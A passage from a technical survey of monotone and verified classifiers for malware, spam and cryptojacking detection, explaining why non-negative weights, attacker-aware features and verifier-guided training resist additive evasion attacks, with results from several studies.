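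The n-gram detector and the spam filters failed completely without the constraint. Adding the 41 most innocent-looking byte sequences was enough to get every malicious file past the n-gram detector. For the spam filters, seven added words were enough in 2006 and four in 2007. No attack succeeded against the non-negative versions, as monotonicity guarantees, so the experiment was more informative about how badly the ordinary models failed and how much the constraint reduced accuracy.

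### The cost in accuracy

The table compares the ordinary version of each detector with its version with non-negative weights when nobody is attacking. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% → 89.4% | 91.3% → 90.8% | 2.8% → 11.2% |
| Byte n-grams | 95.5% → 91.1% | 92.6% → 91.5% | 1.3% → 11.5% |
| Spam, 2006 | 96.5% → 82.6% | 97.4% → 91.2% | 0.7% → 18.0% |
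| Spam, 2007 | 99.7% → 93.6% | 99.9% → 96.2% | 0.1% → 6.0% |

With the constraint, both malware detectors lost accuracy almost entirely because they missed more malware. Their figures imply false alarm rates of 8% to 9% with or without it. Fleshman and colleagues explain that some malicious files contain too few suspicious features to be recognised from those alone. An ordinary detector can use a threshold low enough to flag such files, because benign features lower the scores of legitimate programs. A constrained detector cannot use benign features to lower scores, so its threshold must be high enough to pass legitimate programs that look slightly suspicious, and malicious files with few suspicious features also fall below it.

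A different threshold would not recover the loss, because the constraint made the detectors worse at telling malicious files from harmless ones. The n-gram detector originally gave a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time, and the constraint reduced this to 95.5%. For MalConv, the figure fell from 98.1% to 95.3%.

Fleshman and colleagues argue that this drawback is acceptable because misses are usually more tolerable than false alarms in security products. Their spam results fit this argument less well. For the 2007 collection, the precision, miss rates and share of spam imply that the constraint raised the false alarm rate from well under 1% to about 7%. The constrained 2006 filter flagged roughly 15% of legitimate emails, which few people would accept even if the filter resisted added words well.

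Comparing the filters only on their accuracy without an attack is incomplete, because the ordinary filters caught nothing once the attacker added a few words. An earlier defence against good-word attacks, by Zach Jorgensen and colleagues, had a precision of 77.2% and a miss rate of 25.7% under attack on the 2006 emails. The non-negative filter did better on both measures, and adding words can't raise its miss rate.

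Fleshman and colleagues also suggest running an ordinary and a non-negative model together and switching to the non-negative one when an attack seems to be under way. The non-negative model's confidence could signal an attack, since it tended to be much lower during one. This might recover most of the lost accuracy, but the proof doesn't cover the switch, and an attacker who avoided triggering it would face only the ordinary model.

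### Hard and soft constraints

A softer constraint might reduce accuracy less. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, tested this on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. The features are Boolean (each is either present or absent) and include the permissions that an app requests. An ordinary network can learn a rule such as "A and B without C means malware", which an attacker can defeat by adding C. His test attack added one feature at a time, always the one that lowered the score fastest, and could add only features from the file in which an app declares its components and permissions.

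This attack fooled the ordinary network on 96.7% of the malicious apps and the network with only non-negative weights on none. Without an attack, both networks had a miss rate of 6.29%, but the constraint raised the false alarm rate from 0.21% to 0.75%, or from 21 to 75 of every 10,000 harmless apps. The constraint therefore does not always lead to more misses. Whether misses or false alarms increase depends on the data and on where training puts the threshold.

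Kouzemtchenko then replaced the ban on negative weights with a penalty, hoping to keep a few useful ones. One version penalised the size of each negative weight, and the other its square. The best network trained with the first penalty had more misses, more false alarms and less resistance to the attack than the network with only non-negative weights. The squared penalty gave no meaningful resistance. He suspected that the penalty left small negative weights in place, which a later layer then multiplied by large positive ones. Penalising the signals inside the network instead of the weights did not help much either.

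He also tested distillation, a popular defence at the time, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities. The distilled network resisted direct attacks well, but 95.3% of the altered apps that fooled the ordinary network also fooled it. Distillation had only hidden the slopes that the attack follows, and a proof of monotonicity rules out this kind of failure.

### Where the padding leaked

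In theory, none of the 1,000 files should have got past the non-negative MalConv, but 0.6% did. Fleshman and colleagues traced these failures to padding. MalConv pads every file to 2.1 million symbols with a special end-of-file symbol that should carry no information. In their training data, malicious files were smaller on average than harmless ones, so they contained more padding, and the network learned to treat padding as slight evidence of malice. When the attacker made a file longer, the new bytes replaced some of the padding and removed this evidence.

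The files that got through were small, and the added section made up half of each altered file. They still got through when random bytes replaced the carefully chosen ones, so the attack had not found content that made the files look harmless. The attacker had only added to the file, but the network's input had also lost something, so the altered input was not above the original in the order that the guarantee assumed.

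A proof for MalConv has to define that order in terms of windows. Let S be the set of windows that the network reads, and let φⱼ(w) be the value that filter j gives window w. Max-pooling computes

rⱼ(S) = max φⱼ(w), taken over all windows w in S.

If S′ contains every window in S, then rⱼ(S′) ≥ rⱼ(S), because adding items to a collection cannot lower its maximum. If the weights after the pooling step are all non-negative and the activation functions are non-decreasing, then adding windows cannot lower the final score either, so the whole network is monotone in the set of windows.

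This proof does not restrict φ, so the embedding and the filters can have weights of any sign, as long as each filter value depends on only one window. Suppose a file has two windows, and two filters give them the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6). The attacker adds a third window with the values (0.1, 0.8).

| Pooling and final score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, 2r₁ + r₂ | 2.4 | 2.6 |
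| Maximum, 2r₁ − r₂ | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Average, 2r₁ + r₂ | 1.45 | 1.3 |

The second row shows why the final layers need the constraint. The third shows why averaging does not work, because the new window dilutes the old ones. Summing the filter values would be safe if none of them could be negative.

The freedom in φ can save a lot of accuracy. Herzog and colleagues applied the same argument to Android apps, treating each feature as a window. They measured F1, which combines precision and the share of malware caught, over 30 months of apps newer than the initial training data. A conventional network scored 37.5%, and the same network with only non-negative weights scored 13.1%, a far larger loss than Kouzemtchenko's results would suggest. A max-pooling detector with non-negative weights only in its final layer scored 38.4%, compared with 48.1% without the constraint. None of their five additive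 attacks succeeded against either monotone detector.

### When adding bytes removes windows

The max-pooling proof requires every original window to remain after the attack. Padding breaks this condition because windows full of padding belong to S and disappear when the file grows. Fleshman and colleagues propose fixing the padding symbol's embedding at zero so that it carries no evidence. That should remove most of the problem, but the window where the file ends contains both content and padding, so it still changes when new bytes replace the padding.

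Truncation also breaks the condition. MalConv reads only about the first two megabytes of a file, so material added near the beginning can push later windows past the cutoff. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, consider this a serious limitation of the non-negative defence. The limit existed because training MalConv took 128 gigabytes of graphics memory. They removed it by searching the file for the windows that max-pooling selects, then training on those alone. Memory use no longer depends on the file's length, and the network can read files of more than 100 megabytes.

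Insertions in the middle of a file are a further problem because MalConv's windows start at fixed positions, 500 bytes apart. One inserted byte shifts everything after it and so changes the content of every later window. Fleshman and colleagues expected their defence to work for insertions between a program's functions too, but the max-pooling proof does not support this. If a window started at every byte, an insertion would disrupt only the windows that span that point. The network would then have to process about 500 times as many windows, and it could still miss a malicious pattern that the insertion cut in two.

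The 2020 network also introduced a feature that conflicts with the proof. To combine evidence from distant parts of a file, a second part of the network reads the whole file and multiplies the signals at each position by a factor between 0 and 1. This lets the network treat encryption code, which is typical of ransomware, as less suspicious in a program that never accesses the file system. But the value of a window now depends on the rest of the file, so added material could reduce the signal from a malicious window that is still there. The proof would hold again only if the designer could show that additions never lower these factors.

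### Later evasions and Mal2GCN

*MAL2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2022) cites three later studies in which appended content could still evade the non-negative MalConv. The paper attributes this to the embedding. Byte values are only labels with no natural order, so non-negative weights cannot make the network monotone in the bytes. This point about monotonicity is correct, but it does not explain the evasions, because the max-pooling proof holds for any embedding.

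If the weights after pooling were non-negative, new windows alone could not have lowered the score. The attacks must then have changed or displaced existing windows, probably through padding or truncation. In either case, the assumption that appending only adds to the network's input was wrong.

Kargarnovin and colleagues added harmless code to the source code of one malicious program and compiled 2,000 different versions. The ordinary MalConv detected 7.15% of them and the non-negative one only 0.08%. They suspect that the new code changed the compiled bytes so much that the patterns MalConv relied on were gone. Adding to the source code did not simply add to the compiled file, so the feature map was not monotone.

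Their own detector, Mal2GCN, uses features better suited to this attacker. It reconstructs which functions in a program call which others, and counts how often each function uses 1,000 selected system calls and text strings. Code added to a function can raise these counts but not lower them. Mal2GCN detected all 2,000 versions with non-negative weights throughout, compared with 40% without the constraint. When only the final classifier had non-negative weights, it detected 8.55%, because the earlier layers could still turn added code into a lower signal.

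On the same ordinary files, the constraint also reduced Mal2GCN's accuracy less (from 97.4% to 96.4%) than MalConv's (from 95.0% to 90.5%). The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 2,000 versions came from one program. If the detector flags the original, the proof already implies that it flags every version whose counts have only risen. The guarantee also covers only code added inside existing functions. Mal2GCN averages over all functions, so a new, harmless function could dilute the signal from the malicious ones.

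### Why the method fails for several classes

A malware or spam filter produces one score, which the attacker always wants to lower. An image classifier produces a score for each class, and an attacker may want a cat labeled as a potato or a potato labeled as a cat. Fleshman and colleagues also tested non-negative weights on image classification and found that they gave weak protection.

If a classifier uses softmax, the usual way of turning class scores into probabilities, an attacker can defeat it by adding to the input, even when additions cannot lower any score. Softmax gives class i the probability exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ), where vᵢ is the score of class i and the sum runs over all classes. If "cat" scores 3 and "potato" scores 1, the probability of "cat" is 88%. If an attacker raises the potato score to 5, the probability of "cat" falls to 12%, although its score has not changed.

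Softmax also makes the constraint on the final weights meaningless, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a feature has a weight of −1 for "cat" and 1 for "potato". Adding 1 to both weights gives 0 and 2, which are non-negative and produce the same probabilities. Jan Chorowski and Jacek Zurada had already proved that a non-negative softmax network has an equivalent network without the constraint.

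Fleshman and colleagues replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each class and constrained only the final layers' weights to be non-negative. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each of four image collections. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an attack of moderate strength could no longer make the network choose a particular wrong class with more than about 30% confidence. But low-confidence errors became easier to cause, and stronger attacks still succeeded. The constraint gave no protection against attackers who would accept any wrong answer.

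The problem with softmax can also affect a detector with only two classes. If the detector applies softmax to separate "harmful" and "harmless" outputs, innocent additions to the input can raise the "harmless" output and lower the predicted probability of harm, even if every weight is non-negative. A monotone screening classifier therefore needs a single harm score, with no competing score that an attacker could raise.

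## Malware detectors built on features an attacker can only raise

The attackers who evaded the non-negative MalConv only added to their files, but some of those additions removed evidence from the network's input. Gimenez and colleagues try to prevent this by listing what an attacker can do to a program before they choose any features. Their detectors examine Windows programs without running them. They assume an attacker who alters a finished program with automatic tools and does not have its source code.

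### An order based on the attacker's tools

Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker, such as adding a section to a program or stripping its digital signature. In Gimenez and colleagues' preorder, P ≼ P′ means that some sequence of transformations from M turns P into P′. If the attacker can also turn P′ back into P, for example by restoring a function call that was replaced with an equivalent one, a robust detector must flag both programs or neither.

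Their first proposition is that a monotone feature map φ followed by a monotone classifier f makes a robust detector. If the detector flags P at threshold τ and the attacker turns P into P′, then φ(P′) ≥ φ(P), and therefore

f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ.

This holds however many transformations the attacker uses. A developer can check that φ is monotone by examining each transformation on its own. If no single transformation lowers a feature of any program, including ones the attacker has already altered, no sequence of transformations can.

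The guarantee covers only the transformations listed in M. Every Windows program lists the library functions it imports, and off-the-shelf tools can add functions to that list. Removing one usually requires the source code, which people who rent ready-made malware may not have. The number of imported functions is therefore a safe feature against them, but not against the malware's original author. More transformations in M mean fewer safe features, and Gimenez and colleagues make their certificate conditional on someone updating M as attackers learn new transformations.

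Gimenez and colleagues argue that malware attackers can change almost any feature of a file, at least in one direction, by adding useless sections or calls. They therefore reject the option of using only features that attackers cannot change, which would in principle remove the need for a monotone classifier.

### Counts and proportions

Suppose a detector treats digits as suspicious because they often encode hidden data. A malicious program contains 1,000 readable characters, 200 of them digits, and the attacker adds a string of 1,000 letters.

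| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of digits | 200 | 200 |
| Number of letters | 800 | 1,800 |
| Share of digits | 20% | 10% |
| Share of letters | 80% | 90% |

A detector that flags programs with at least 150 digits still flags this program, but one that flags programs with at least 15% digits no longer does, although both are monotone in the feature they use. The shares in a histogram always add up to 100%, so any change to a histogram lowers at least one share. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes histograms of this kind, which Gimenez and colleagues advise against using.

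An attacker can also lower some counts. For example, if a detector counts how often a program opens a file and encrypts it in the very next call, an attacker can lower the count by inserting a harmless call between the two. Grouping counts into ranges causes a similar problem, because a feature that is 1 when a program writes four to seven files drops to 0 when it writes an eighth. A feature that is 1 when the program writes at least four files avoids this problem, since it stays at 1 as the program writes more.

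Logs of what a program does while it runs also have a natural order, because they only get longer. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone neural networks to these logs. New lines can raise but never lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so harmless-looking activity cannot hide what the program has already done. This suits detectors that run on a user's machine, because they can stop a program as soon as its score reaches the threshold, without waiting for later activity.

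### Features chosen by hand

Choosing features by how attackers can change them predates this general theory. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) started with about 200,000 features of Windows programs. The features came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products and also runs them in an isolated environment. Each feature was either present or absent, and Incer and colleagues considered whether an attacker could easily add it, remove it, or do both. They dropped the features that attackers could easily both add and remove, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, which an attacker can replace by using a proxy.

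Incer and colleagues redesigned other features to make them monotone. An attacker can strip Microsoft's signature from a program but can hardly obtain it for malware, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing. Malware can load a library at startup or while it runs, and an attacker can easily switch between the two. They therefore merged the features for these two cases into one that records whether the program loads the library at all. For the same reason, they replaced the separate features for each packing tool with a single feature for any packing tool. About 100,000 features remained.

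These choices depend on judgements about how hard each change is for an attacker. Incer and colleagues claim only that removing an imported library is not trivial and may break the malware, not that it is impossible. Their guarantee covers any number of easy changes by an attacker who knows the whole classifier, but not an attacker who is willing to rewrite the program.

The classifier was a set of 1,000 boosted decision trees, small trees whose outputs add up to a score, rather than a neural network. Incer and colleagues tested it on 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014 and counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. At each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone trees caught 61.9% of the malware with a false alarm rate of 1.0%. Ordinary trees with all the features caught 74.6% with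 a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

Incer and colleagues call this gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It ranged from 8 to 20 points across the five dates. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from the monotone constraint and how much from dropping half the features.

Herzog and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on Android apps, using the same 10,000 features for monotone and ordinary boosted trees. The monotone trees had an F1 of 23.9%, compared with 38.1% for the ordinary trees. None of the additive attacks evaded the monotone trees, while the strongest attack evaded the ordinary trees every time.

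Some of this loss is unavoidable for any monotone classifier that uses those features. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, the classifier must score the harmless app at least as high, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 features, 14% when it uses 100,000 and only 3% when it can read every feature of an app. More detailed features can therefore reduce the loss from monotonicity.

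Both of Incer and colleagues' classifiers also became less accurate over time. The versions trained in March 2013 caught only 44% (monotone) and 47% (ordinary) of the malware in June 2014, and their false alarm rates had risen to around 4%. Developers therefore have to retrain a monotone detector, like any other, to recognise new malware.

### The certified detector of Gimenez and colleagues

Gimenez and colleagues chose just 40 features for their own certified detector. Some indicate tampering, such as a missing signature. Others are hard to lower automatically, such as the number of sections or imported functions.

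They trained several classifiers on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless programs. They tested them on 4,611 other harmless programs and 55,000 malicious ones from 550 malware families absent from the training data. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. They also ran eight automatic attacks, each limited to a minute, on 200 malicious programs that the classifier had detected. In the table, a program counts as resisting only if all eight attacks failed.

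| Classifier | 40 features: AUC | 40 features: resisted | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

The certificate applies only to the two monotone classifiers with the 40 features, and they were by far the least accurate. An AUC of 69% is poor for a malware detector. The ordinary network with the same features also resisted every attack, and its AUC was 21 points higher, but there is no proof that it would resist other attacks. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, the best compromise, although three of the 200 programs evaded it.

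With the EMBER features, the attacks evaded the monotone network more often than the ordinary one. The first proposition does not apply because attackers can lower many of these features, which can lower a monotone classifier's score but never raise it.

The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it is a poor measure of how many programs a detector catches at a false alarm rate of 1% or less. Incer and colleagues' figures are more useful here, but the two experiments used different programs and features, so it is hard to compare how much performance each detector lost by being monotone.

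### Running a monotone detector beside an ordinary one

Incer and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy they had lost by flagging a program if either of the two classifiers flagged it. Once the monotone classifier flags a program, an attacker cannot remove that flag with easy changes, so the combination still flags the program. Unlike the switch that Fleshman and colleagues proposed, this combination does not have to recognise an attack before it can respond.

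The drawback is that the false alarms of both classifiers count, so each needs a stricter threshold. For the test in November 2013, the results at a false alarm rate of 1.1% were:

| Detector | Malware caught without an attack | Malware caught with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone trees alone | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Combination | 72.9% | 55.9% |

The combination gave up guaranteed detection of about 6% of the malware but caught 11% more when nobody attacked. Over all five dates, it caught an average of 75% at a false alarm rate of about 1%, roughly as much as the ordinary trees alone. Its monotone part caught 56%, so on this data the combination guaranteed detection of more than half of the malware with almost no loss of detection in ordinary use.

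Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in Defender, its antivirus product, deploying its first monotone models in late 2018. It credits Incer and colleagues with the idea. The models use logistic regression, which adds up weighted features as the toy filter does and converts the sum into a probability. They ignore every feature that counts as evidence of harmlessness. Microsoft acknowledges that the monotone models catch less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both kinds together.

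By 2019, Defender used three monotone models, and one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. Microsoft reported this figure itself and gave no false alarm rate, but the figure suggests that attackers do disguise malware with harmless features and that monotone models catch some of it. Microsoft's documentation for Defender, which mentions a test from 2023, still lists the models.

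Microsoft's experience also shows why signatures are risky evidence of harmlessness. Some attackers impersonated registered businesses and tricked certificate authorities into issuing them trusted certificates. LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies, carried a trusted signature. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures. Incer and colleagues counted a signature only if the signer was well known and had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their data. This rule would exclude most fake businesses, but an attacker who stole a qualifying company's signing key could still lower a program's score.

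Defender makes its final decision using further models that combine the individual classifiers' scores. Padding can still lower the scores of the ordinary classifiers, so the guarantee holds for the final decision only if those lower scores can't outweigh a flag from a monotone model. Microsoft does not claim that its combination has this property. Its results are therefore evidence that monotone models are useful in practice, but they don't prove that the guarantee holds for Defender as a whole.

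### Why suitable features always exist

The certified detector's low accuracy has more to do with the choice of features than with the limits of monotone classifiers. Gimenez and colleagues' second proposition states that every robust detector, whatever its design, is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitable features. A further step g can turn the original features φ(P) into new ones, g(φ(P)), on which a monotone classifier gives exactly the same scores as the original detector.

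The simplest choice is to let g compute the original detector's score and use that score as the only new feature. The new classifier then just returns the feature it receives, which is a monotone function. If the original detector is robust at every threshold, no allowed transformation can lower its score, so the new feature map is monotone too. Gimenez and colleagues' proof allows other choices of g, but it also relies on the ranking that the original scores provide. (If the detector is robust at only one threshold, the argument works for its yes-or-no decision instead of its score.)

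The proposition means that monotonicity itself does not limit accuracy. If an accurate and robust detector exists, then with the right features an equally accurate monotone one exists too. The argument does not depend on the inputs being programs, so it would also hold for prompts once someone had defined which rewordings an attacker can make.

But the proof doesn't help find the features, because its simplest construction starts from a robust detector. It also doesn't show that an accurate robust detector exists. If attackers can turn a malicious program into one that also occurs among harmless programs, every robust detector must either miss the original malicious program or flag the harmless one.

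Sometimes the right features are easy to find. A detector that lowers its score when it finds Microsoft's signature is robust against attackers who can only strip signatures, but its score is not monotonically increasing in that feature. Incer and colleagues reverse the feature, setting it to 1 when the signature is missing, which makes the score monotonically increasing without losing information.

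### Learning the features from attacks

Gimenez and colleagues designed ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation) to find such features automatically. In their example, an attacker replaces calls to the function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent function, CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers the CreateFile count by one and raises the CreateFileEx count by one. The total number of calls to the two functions stays the same, so the total is a safe feature while the CreateFile count alone is not.

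ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of programs before and after an attack. Its first layer multiplies the list of features by a matrix L, with no added constants and no activation function. A monotone network then computes the score from the results. Training jointly reduces the classification error, a penalty for every known attack that lowers an output of the first layer, and a penalty for mixing features. The last penalty favors keeping features separate unless combining them helps.

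In the example, the attack changes the two counts by (−1, 1). If one output of the first layer gives the counts weights u and v, the attack changes that output by v − u, so v must be at least as large as u. If the attacker can also swap the calls back, u must be at least as large as v. The weights must then be equal, so the output can use only a multiple of the two counts' total.

The third proposition states when this method gives a real guarantee. Consider every change that a single transformation in M can make to the features of any program. Suppose that there are finitely many such changes, that the developer knows them all, and that the first layer turns each of them into a list without negative numbers. An attacker who applies n transformations changes the features by δ₁ + … + δₙ, where each δ is one of the known changes. Because the first layer is linear,

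Lφ(P′) − Lφ(P) = Lδ₁ + … + Lδₙ ≥ 0.

No output of the first layer falls, so the monotone network's score cannot fall either.

Requiring finitely many changes is a strong assumption. Replacing one call changes the counts by the same amount in every program, but the effect of an edit on a proportion depends on the program. In the earlier example, the first 1,000 added letters lowered the share of digits by 10 percentage points, and another 1,000 would lower it by only about 3. Since the number of possible programs is unlimited, so is the number of possible changes. EMBER includes such proportions, so the proposition does not cover ERDALT when it uses those features.

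There are two further reasons the proposition may not apply to a trained detector. First, a developer knows only the changes made by attacks already collected. Second, a penalty discourages negative outputs but doesn't rule them out, as Liu and colleagues found when the slopes of their networks kept ending up slightly below zero. A developer could check a finite list of changes after training, but Gimenez and colleagues state that ERDALT is not certified.

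They compared ERDALT with other defences on the EMBER features, using the same programs and attacks as before. Each defence could learn from 1,033 examples of altered malware. One alternative was adversarial training, which adds such examples to the training data. Another kept only the features whose values never fell in the examples.

| Detector | AUC | Resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
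| Network with the linear layer only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Network with the monotone constraint only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT (both) | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest with adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Random forest, only features that never fell | 95.2% | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees, only features that never fell | 86.7% | 100% |

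When the network had the linear layer, adding the monotone constraint raised the share of programs that resisted evasion from 91% to 96%. Without that layer, the constraint made the network less accurate and easier to evade. ERDALT kept far more of the information in EMBER than simple selection did, because it could combine byte and string features that are unsafe on their own.

The random forest that used only features whose values had never fallen was more accurate than ERDALT and resisted every attack. Random forests were also more accurate than networks when neither had a defence, so part of ERDALT's disadvantage may come from using a network. Based on these figures, a developer who wants good results against known attacks has little reason to choose ERDALT.

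The attacks were also a fairly weak test, because they all came from one software package and used a detector's outputs but not its weights. Even a detector that resisted the attacks on all 200 programs might fail on up to about 1.5% of similar ones, by the usual statistical rule for zero failures in 200 trials. An attacker with a transformation missing from the 1,033 examples could succeed much more often, since nothing in ERDALT's training stops that transformation from lowering the score.

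## Spam-account classifiers trained against a verifier

ERDALT's training discourages violations but doesn't check that the finished detector has none. Chen and colleagues make that check part of the training. A verifier searches the partly trained classifier for two inputs that violate a stated property, training corrects the classifier on that pair, and the cycle repeats until the verifier proves that no such pair is left. They used this method to train detectors for Twitter accounts that send spam, spam links on Twitter, and cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

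### Five properties

Each property compares the scores of two inputs, x and x′. Let F be the raw score, which can be any real number, and let g(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)) be the corresponding probability. The classifier flags an input when this probability is at least 50%, or equivalently when F ≥ 0.

The first property is monotonicity in a chosen feature j:

If xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i ≠ j, then F(x) ≤ F(x′).

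In the cryptojacking detector, feature j could be the number of web workers, background threads that let a page run several calculations at once. Starting more of them should not make a page look more innocent. If the score should fall as a feature rises, as it might with the age of a Twitter account, the developer reverses the feature's sign.

Monotonicity only helps if the attacker can move the feature in one direction. Spammers can make an account's profile description as long or as short as they like, so if the score rises with length, they will shorten the description. Incer and colleagues simply dropped features of this kind from their malware detector. The second property, stability, lets the developer keep such a feature but limits how much it can matter:

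If xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i ≠ j, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.

When c = 0, the classifier must ignore the feature, and a larger c lets the feature affect the score more. If c is 0.5 and a spam account scores 1.2, changing the description cannot bring the score below 0.7, so the account stays flagged.

These limits add up when an attacker changes several features. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues class 8 of the 15 features in the spam-account data as low-cost, meaning that a spammer can change them without spending much or arousing suspicion. If each of the eight can lower the score by 0.5, together they can lower it by 4, which is enough to undo a detection to which the classifier assigned 98% probability.

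The third property, high confidence, therefore treats the set J of low-cost features as a whole:

If xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i outside J, and g(F(x)) ≥ δ, then g(F(x′)) ≥ 0.5.

If the classifier is confident enough, an account stays flagged no matter what values the attacker gives its cheap features. A simple way to ensure this is to limit the fall in the raw score to g⁻¹(δ), the score at which the probability equals δ. For δ = 90%, the limit is about 2.2, so an account that scores 2.5 keeps a score of at least 0.3.

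The high-confidence property is demanding because the detections it guarantees can't depend on the cheap features at all. If an account stays flagged whatever values those features take, a classifier without them could have flagged it too. The cheap features can still help with less certain detections, which the property doesn't cover.

Redundancy is a weaker version for developers who cannot afford that. They divide the low-cost features into groups J₁, …, Jₘ:

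If x and x′ differ only within one group, and g(F(x)) ≥ δ, then g(F(x′)) ≥ 0.5.

For example, one group might describe the profile and another the account's posting habits. To undo a confident detection, a spammer has to change features in at least two groups, so rewriting the whole profile but posting as before is not enough. If a classifier has the high-confidence property for all these features at the same δ, it also has the redundancy property.

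The last property, small neighbourhood, covers small changes to all features at once, including the expensive ones:

If |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εσᵢ for every i, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ cε.

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i, and scaling by it puts features with different units on a common scale. If account age has a standard deviation of 300 days and ε is 0.1, the property covers age changes of up to 30 days.

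### Why the guarantee has to cover impossible accounts

All five properties hold for every pair of inputs that meets the condition, including inputs that no real account could produce. That may look like wasted effort, but the arithmetic above depends on it. Suppose a classifier uses both an account's number of followers and the ratio of followers to accounts followed. A spammer who buys followers changes both features together. To limit the effect, one can change the features one at a time:

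F(x) − F(x′) = [F(x) − F(x″)] + [F(x″) − F(x′)] ≤ 2c,

where x″ has the new number of followers but the old ratio. No account looks like x″, since the two numbers contradict each other. Stability still applies to it because the guarantee is global. If a developer had checked stability only around real accounts from a test set, the second bracket would have no limit.

Calzavara and colleagues ran such a local check on the same two Twitter datasets. Their method builds boosted trees that are easy to verify. In an ordinary set of trees, changing one feature can alter the output of many trees at once, which makes the worst attack hard to find. Verifying even local robustness is NP-complete for general tree ensembles. The method spaces the thresholds for each feature so far apart that a limited change can affect at most one tree through that feature. The verifier can then work out the attacks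 on each tree separately and combine them.

They trained a separate classifier for each property and checked three of them around every test input. Brackets show the percentage-point difference from the best ordinary boosted trees.

| Property | Spam accounts: accuracy | Spam accounts: seconds to verify | Spam links: accuracy | Spam links: seconds to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 95% (0) | 3 | 97% (−2) | 12 |
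| Limited fall from cheap features | 94% (−1) | 1 | 99% (0) | 8 |
| Small neighbourhood | 93% (−2) | 1 | 99% (0) | 4 |

Every property held for every test input, and accuracy fell only slightly. But the account data has only 4,000 test inputs. By the rule of three, a property that held for all of them could still fail for up to about 1 in 1,300 similar accounts, at 95% confidence. A spammer can search for one of those accounts or create one unlike any in the test set. Calzavara and colleagues leave global guarantees to future work.

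### A classifier made of rules

Chen and colleagues' classifier is a logic ensemble rather than a standard neural network. It is a list of rules such as "the page contains mining code and starts at least two web workers". Each rule has a positive or negative weight, and the raw score is the sum of the weights of all rules that apply. A decision tree can be written in this form, because each path from its root to a leaf is a rule. In *REGLO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues describe the logic ensemble as a decision tree-like classifier.

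Rules are hard to train by gradient descent. A test such as "at least two web workers" is either true or false, so a slight shift in its threshold usually changes nothing and leaves the optimiser no gradient to follow. Chen and colleagues replace the sharp tests with smooth curves during training, so the optimiser can adjust thresholds as well as weights. The verifier then checks the sharp version of the rules.

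Sharp rules make verification easier. If no test has a threshold between 1,000 and 1,001 followers, the classifier gives the same output for both counts if all else is equal. The unlimited possible inputs therefore reduce to a finite number of combinations of true and false test results, which suits the kind of solver that others use to check neural networks for monotonicity.

To see the encoding, take a toy detector with two features: h, which is 1 if a page contains mining code, and w, the number of web workers. Its tests are w ≥ 1, w ≥ 2 and h = 1. The verifier gives each test a variable, p₁, p₂ and q, that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. It adds p₂ ≤ p₁, because a page with at least two workers also has at least one. A rule that needs both p₂ and q gets its own variable r, with

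r ≤ p₂, r ≤ q and r ≥ p₂ + q − 1.

These inequalities force r to be 1 when both tests are true and 0 otherwise. The score is then a weighted sum of such variables.

The verifier makes a second copy of everything for x′. To test monotonicity in the number of workers, it links the two copies with the constraints q = q′, p₁ ≤ p₁′ and p₂ ≤ p₂′. The solver then maximizes F(x) − F(x′). If the maximum is zero or less, the classifier is monotone in w for every possible page. Otherwise, the solver's answer describes two pages that form a counterexample.

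Other properties need different links. For stability, p₁′ and p₂′ can take any values that are consistent with each other, and the solver checks whether the difference can exceed c. The search remains exact, but every new rule adds variables to both copies and may slow it down.

### One round of training

Training alternates between two steps, which Chen and colleagues call the booster and the fixer. The booster adds rules to improve accuracy, as boosted trees do. The new rules may break a property that held before, so the fixer repairs the whole classifier.

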